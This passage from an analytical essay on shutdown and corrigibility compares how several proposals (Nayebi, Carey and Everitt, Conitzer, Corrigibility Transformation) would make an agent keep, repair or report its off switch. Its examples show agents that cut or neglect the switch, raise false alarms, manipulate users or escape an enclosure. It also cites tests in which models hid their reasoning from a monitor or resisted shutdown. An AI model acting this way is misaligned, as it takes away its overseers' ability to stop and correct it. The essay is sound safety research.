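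Nayebi gives the agent five utility functions, or heads, and has it maximise their weighted sum. The setting is the off-switch game in which each side sees only part of the situation, but here the machine also sends a message before it acts, waits or switches itself off. If it acts without asking, it disables the switch. The table shows what each head scores and one possible set of weights.

| Head | Score | Example weight |
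|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the move leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged, falling to −1 as the change grows | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if the move leaves a list of other measures, such as the power supply, unchanged, falling to −1 | 3 |
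| Task | the ordinary task utility, here between −1 and 1 | 1 |

Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights in this order, B for the largest task utility, and c for the size of the smallest impact the machine can have above zero. Nayebi requires three gaps between the weights:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

In the example, B and c are both 1, so the machine either has full impact or none. If it waits but lies, has full impact and does as badly as possible at its task, it scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts without asking, it scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, even if everything else goes perfectly, so waiting is always better. The other two gaps between weights make truth better than lies and no impact better than some. The task score matters only when moves tie on the other heads. A finer measure of impact needs larger weights. If the machine can have an impact as small as 0.01,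 α₄ has to be more than 200 times α₅.

By Theorem 1, the best policy in this one-round game always waits, leaves the switch as it is, sends only true messages, has no impact on the listed measures and otherwise pursues the task. The theorem assumes that the designers have written every head correctly and that the machine finds the best policy, but not that the human is rational or well informed. In the original off-switch game, a robot that became sure of its plan lost its reason to keep its switch. Nayebi's machine waits even when it is certain, because waiting earns it 7. It also waits when the human is usually wrong. In the version with many rounds, every action without approval counts as a failure, so a warehouse robot built this way would ask before moving each pallet.

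### What the switch score protects

The proof of Theorem 1 does not rely on the switch-access head. Nayebi reasons that waiting never disables the switch, so a machine that always waits gets a perfect score on that head, and α₂ appears in none of the three gaps.

Valuing a working switch matters more when the robot can choose between plans. If the warehouse robot drives through the cable duct and cuts a perfect wire, it loses 5. The shortcut gains it at most 2 on the task, so it takes the long way round. The indifferent robot took the same shortcut to gain 0.1 of a pallet.

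Nayebi's score gives the robot a reason not to damage the wire, but also a reason not to repair it if it rusts through, because the score falls when the chance of a working switch changes in either direction. Mending a dead wire raises that chance from 0 to 1 and lowers the score by 5, so the robot leaves the wire dead and keeps a perfect score. Nayebi intends the head to preserve access to shutdown, not to maximise it. But the 2015 criteria include a tendency to repair broken safety measures, which this score discourages.

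The machine has no reason to report the fault either. The truthfulness head gives the maximum score to any machine that sends no false messages, even one that stays silent. Among true messages with no impact, the machine picks whichever is best for its task.

These results depend on what the head compares the switch with. In the version published in February 2026, the baseline is the condition the switch would be in if the machine did nothing for one step while people and the world carried on. In Nayebi's extended version of 2025, the baseline is the switch's current condition. Suppose the wire carries 90 per cent of signals today and will carry 80 per cent tomorrow unless somebody intervenes. In the last two rows of the table, an electrician has come to remove the button on the owners' orders. The scores shown are before weighting.

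| What the robot does | Score, 2025 baseline | Score, 2026 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the wire corrode | −0.1 | 0 |
| Keeps it at 90 per cent | 0 | −0.1 |
| Restores it to 100 per cent | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Cuts it | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Lets the electrician remove the button | −0.9 | 0 |
| Stops the electrician | 0 | −0.9 |

With the 2025 baseline, the robot prevents further rust but also guards the button against its owners. With the 2026 baseline, it doesn't interfere with the rust or the owners. Neither baseline distinguishes decay from a decision by the owners, and an agent needs that distinction to maintain the switch for them.

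### Errors and later rounds

Theorem 2 allows for errors. Suppose the designers' estimate of the total score is never off by more than 0.01, and the machine's policy falls short of the best one by at most 0.01. With the example weights, the chance that the machine acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or has an impact is then at most about 12 per cent. The total score can range from −20 to 12, so an error of 0.01 is already very small.

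Theorem 3 extends the result to a machine that acts over many rounds and can start other agents. Its bound holds only if the smallest advantage of a correct move over an unsafe one exceeds everything the machine could gain or lose in later rounds. The machine discounts later rounds by a factor γ, so this condition restricts the theorem to short-sighted machines. Nayebi calculates that, even in the best case, suitable weights exist only when γ is below 1/3.

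The true limit seems to be lower. The calculation raises only α₄, but the weights above it have to rise too, which puts more at stake in later rounds. With the weights in order, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of the size of the worst score a round can have (−20 in the example). The theorem requires the margin to be more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times that size, which is possible only if γ is below 1/11. The machine would then care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about this one, which is too little for a construction project. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards, or capping their size. If the cap is the same in every round, clipping cannot help once γ reaches 1/2, because the later rounds together can still outweigh the present one.

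The bound on the chance of a failure also weakens quickly, growing by a factor of 1/γ each round. With γ at 0.05, it is 8,000 times larger in the fourth round than in the first. A second part of the theorem uses a meter that runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. If no failure occurs over T rounds, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For ten rounds and a level of 0.9, that is 96 per cent, which rules out very little. A third part guarantees the human a gain only if every safe round is already worth the maximum and the machine makes no errors.

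Theorem 3 covers subagents by assumption. The action that starts a new agent copies the five heads into it, so the theorem does not show that the machine would choose to build stoppable agents. The theorem would cover the crane software in the construction example only if the designers treated each crane controller as a new agent and gave it all five heads.

An attacker could still overwrite the heads. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate the conditions. Over a limited number of steps, people can simulate an agent and estimate how often it violates them. The proposed test declares an agent safe when that estimate is below a quarter, so it can pass an agent that violates the conditions in one run out of ten.

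### Forbidding a broken switch

Carey and Everitt propose constraining the agent to policies that meet the three conditions of shutdown instructability (obedience, vigilance and caution) and having it maximise its ordinary reward among them. If any such policy exists, the agent follows one (Proposition 19). The proof is immediate because the constraints restate the definition.

An agent under the obedience constraint cannot neglect the shutdown mechanism to do better at its task. The construction agent has to write the careful software, however much the delay reduces its reward. The warehouse robot has to make sure the wire is mended, but it can call an electrician rather than mend it itself, because the constraint requires only that a shutdown request lead to shutdown.

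If the constraint is taken strictly, no policy can satisfy it, because no real wire carries every signal. Designers could instead require the wire to carry 99.99 per cent of signals, but the robot would then maintain it only to that standard, and the designers would have to justify the figure.

Carey and Everitt see a deeper problem with the other two constraints, vigilance and caution, whose definitions both contain the human's true utility function. Anyone who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need to give instructions. Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that needs this function is not a satisfactory solution, because a corrigible agent is supposed to protect people when its designers have got the utility function wrong. They hope other methods can approximate the two constraints. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour small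 or reversible effects, which don't require knowing exactly what people value.

Obedience does not raise this difficulty, because an agent can maintain a wire without knowing what its supervisor values, although it has to know what counts as shutting down. Designers could therefore require only obedience, which would protect the wire, the shutdown code and the cranes. The agent would still be free to withhold information from the supervisor, or to make itself so indispensable that she would be unwilling to stop it.

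A variant of the algorithm drops the button from the requirement, so the agent need only shut down whenever shutdown would be better for the human. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. Such an agent could stop at the right moments on its own judgement and leave its button broken. Carey and Everitt object that people who changed their minds would then have lost control. In their chatbot example, a shutdown-aligned agent manipulates the user and does the opposite of what the user asks, but still stops when the user would want it to. If the user comes to want simple obedience, this agent fails them every time.

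### Agents that want to be switched off

An agent whose main goal is to be shut down has the most direct reason to keep its switch working. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), proposes giving an AI this primary goal, with the useful task as a fallback. The AI works inside a deliberately weak enclosure within a much stronger one, with a shutdown button between the two. It does its task if it cannot get out of the inner enclosure, but an AI capable enough to be dangerous gets out and presses the button, which shuts it down. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss a similar design in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), along with the option of letting the AI reach the button as a reward for completing tasks.

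This agent would repair its wire. The warehouse robot with the simple joined function also did so when shutdown was worth 20, and for the same reason it was willing to frighten the staff. Conitzer tries to contain that danger by treating the ability to manipulate people as one of the capabilities that should open the inner enclosure. For example, the designers could set up a website that releases the AI when anyone visits, so that an AI able to manipulate people would find it easier to get someone to visit the site than to cause harm. The designers would have to foresee every dangerous capability and provide an exit for each.

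Conitzer argues that the button must work. If it did not, the AI might go on acting after pressing it, by gathering resources to make sure it is pressed or by pressing it repeatedly. An AI that wants to press the button might find a way to do so without shutting down, while one that wants to be shut down might choose a disastrous method. Conitzer therefore suggests the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. An AI that wants to stay off might also build other systems to keep it off.

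The AI could waste its working time trying to escape, though Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that it soon does better by giving up and doing the task. A slower danger is that the AI reaches the button only after people have come to depend on it for years.

### Searching for loopholes

Soares and colleagues objected to penalty terms because the agent will search for whatever the definition misses. The same objection applies to any design that writes the switch into the objective.

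*Corrigibility Transformation* illustrates the pattern with a small grid world. An agent has to reach a target tile, and on the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables these requests. Without intervention, the agent's best policy is to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If they reward acceptance, it loops back to trigger extra requests. The designers could penalise both refusing and pressing the button here, but in a richer world they could not list every way of blocking a request.

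The paper's transformation avoids the list, because an agent that can refuse requests without losing anything never gains by giving something up to block them. It could still block a request if doing so left it no worse off, so the designers have to ensure that disrupting the channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The method gives the agent no reason to maintain the channel, because the agent values each action as if it were going to refuse. The warehouse robot would therefore still take the shortcut through the cable duct.

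The objection is weaker against a penalty for neglect than against a penalty for escape. An agent indifferent to a press gains only the effort it saves by leaving a wire dead, so the penalty doesn't have to overcome a desire to stay on. But the agent still looks for the least work that satisfies the definition, as the robot did when it connected the supervisor's lamp to a battery. A dead wire is more dangerous when it looks sound, because the supervisor relies on it.

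Rewarding upkeep can also give the robot a new motive to damage the wire. Suppose the designers give it a reward of 0.5 for each repair, and cutting the wire and mending it each take as long as moving 0.1 of a pallet. The robot then gets 25 for a day of cutting and mending the wire, compared with 10 for a day of moving pallets. Scoring the condition of the wire instead of the repairs removes this incentive, but the score then depends on how accurately that condition is measured.

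Nayebi relies on independent measurement. An agent that proposed a flawed sensor would lose points, because the baseline depends on how the world behaves without the agent, not on the agent's policy. Separate monitors could estimate that baseline. The extended version describes the remaining risk as a matter of data and evaluation quality.

The theorems require more accurate measurements than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, learning each head to within a small mean-squared error, which is an average, is enough for safety. But Theorems 2 and 3 assume that the estimated score is never far from the true one in any possible history. A head could be accurate on average and badly wrong in a few odd situations, and a machine that searches for high scores will tend to find them. The 2015 objection therefore still applies, because the theorems' assumptions require the designers to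 rule out exploitable errors in advance.

### Too much upkeep

An agent can also give the switch too much priority, as Soares and colleagues warned when they rejected having an agent maintain it regardless of what else it had to give up. If an agent tries to make the switch as reliable as possible and puts this strictly ahead of its other work, it will keep testing the switch, because each test raises its confidence slightly and no amount of other work can outweigh that gain. Nayebi's switch-access head avoids endless testing by rewarding the agent for leaving the switch unchanged, but this reward also discourages repair.

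Protecting the overseers can be more intrusive than protecting the wire. Suppose the warehouse robot is under the vigilance constraint and its supervisor leaves for a half-hour lunch. It could halt until she returns, losing about 0.6 of a pallet, or raise a false alarm to bring her back to her desk, losing almost nothing. A constrained agent picks the option that leaves it with more reward, which here is the false alarm. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent might manipulate a person into being vigilant, as long as the good it does elsewhere makes up for the harm.

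### What upkeep is worth

Ordinary maintenance planning offers a way to set the amount of upkeep. Suppose the robot's wire fails silently on one day in 1,000, and a test that finds and fixes the fault takes as long as moving 0.01 of a pallet. The supervisor needs the button on one day in 100, and each failed attempt to stop the robot does damage worth 1,000 pallets. If the robot tests the wire every *n* days, a fault lasts *n*/2 days on average before the robot finds it. The daily loss, in pallets, is

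0.01/*n* + 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.001 × *n*/2 = 0.01/*n* + 0.005*n*

The first term is the time spent on testing, and the second is the expected damage. The total is smallest when *n* is about 1.4, so the robot should test the wire roughly every day and a half. If it tested every minute of an eight-hour day, it would lose 4.8 pallets, almost half its output.

The designers have to supply the figure for the damage, because the robot's U_N does not contain it. This is a mild form of the problem Carey and Everitt found with vigilance, but here a rough estimate is enough. If the designers overstate the damage a thousandfold, the robot tests the wire about 22 times a day and loses 0.22 of a pallet, or 2 per cent of its output. If they understate it a thousandfold, the robot tests every 45 days, and the expected damage is again about 0.22 of a pallet a day.

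Estimation errors matter more in one-off choices. The construction agent writes its crane software only once. If a press would cause damage of 1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected damage is 10, which is 100 times the 0.1 units lost by writing the careful version. The agent should therefore write the careful version, but if it underestimates the damage by a factor of 1,000, it will choose the careless one.

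Reporting a fault is easier to justify than either. At ten pallets a day, a one-second message uses time in which the robot could move about 0.0003 of a pallet. On the figures above, a dead wire causes expected damage equal to 10 pallets a day, so the message would be worth sending even if the designers had overstated that damage ten-thousandfold. Designers unsure how much repair to ask for could start by requiring the agent to report faults and leave the repairs to people.

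### Tests on trained agents

Neither Nayebi nor Conitzer reports an experiment. Nayebi's extended version suggests how developers might measure the heads in a language model, for example by measuring deference as the probability the model assigns to ending its output. The 2026 version adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

In grid-world experiments in *Corrigibility Transformation*, standard training produced agents that avoided shutdown, while agents trained on the transformed goal accepted it. In a test on language models, changing only the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any trajectory, the record of an agent's steps through a task, into a shutdown test. It cites a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin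 Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, who found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown.

These experiments test whether agents accept, avoid or resist shutdown. They do not show whether a trained agent would repair or report a broken stop control. A model that stopped on command every time could still fail to report a stop control it had found disconnected. To test this, researchers would have to plant such a fault where the agent comes across it during other work, and make reporting it take a little effort.
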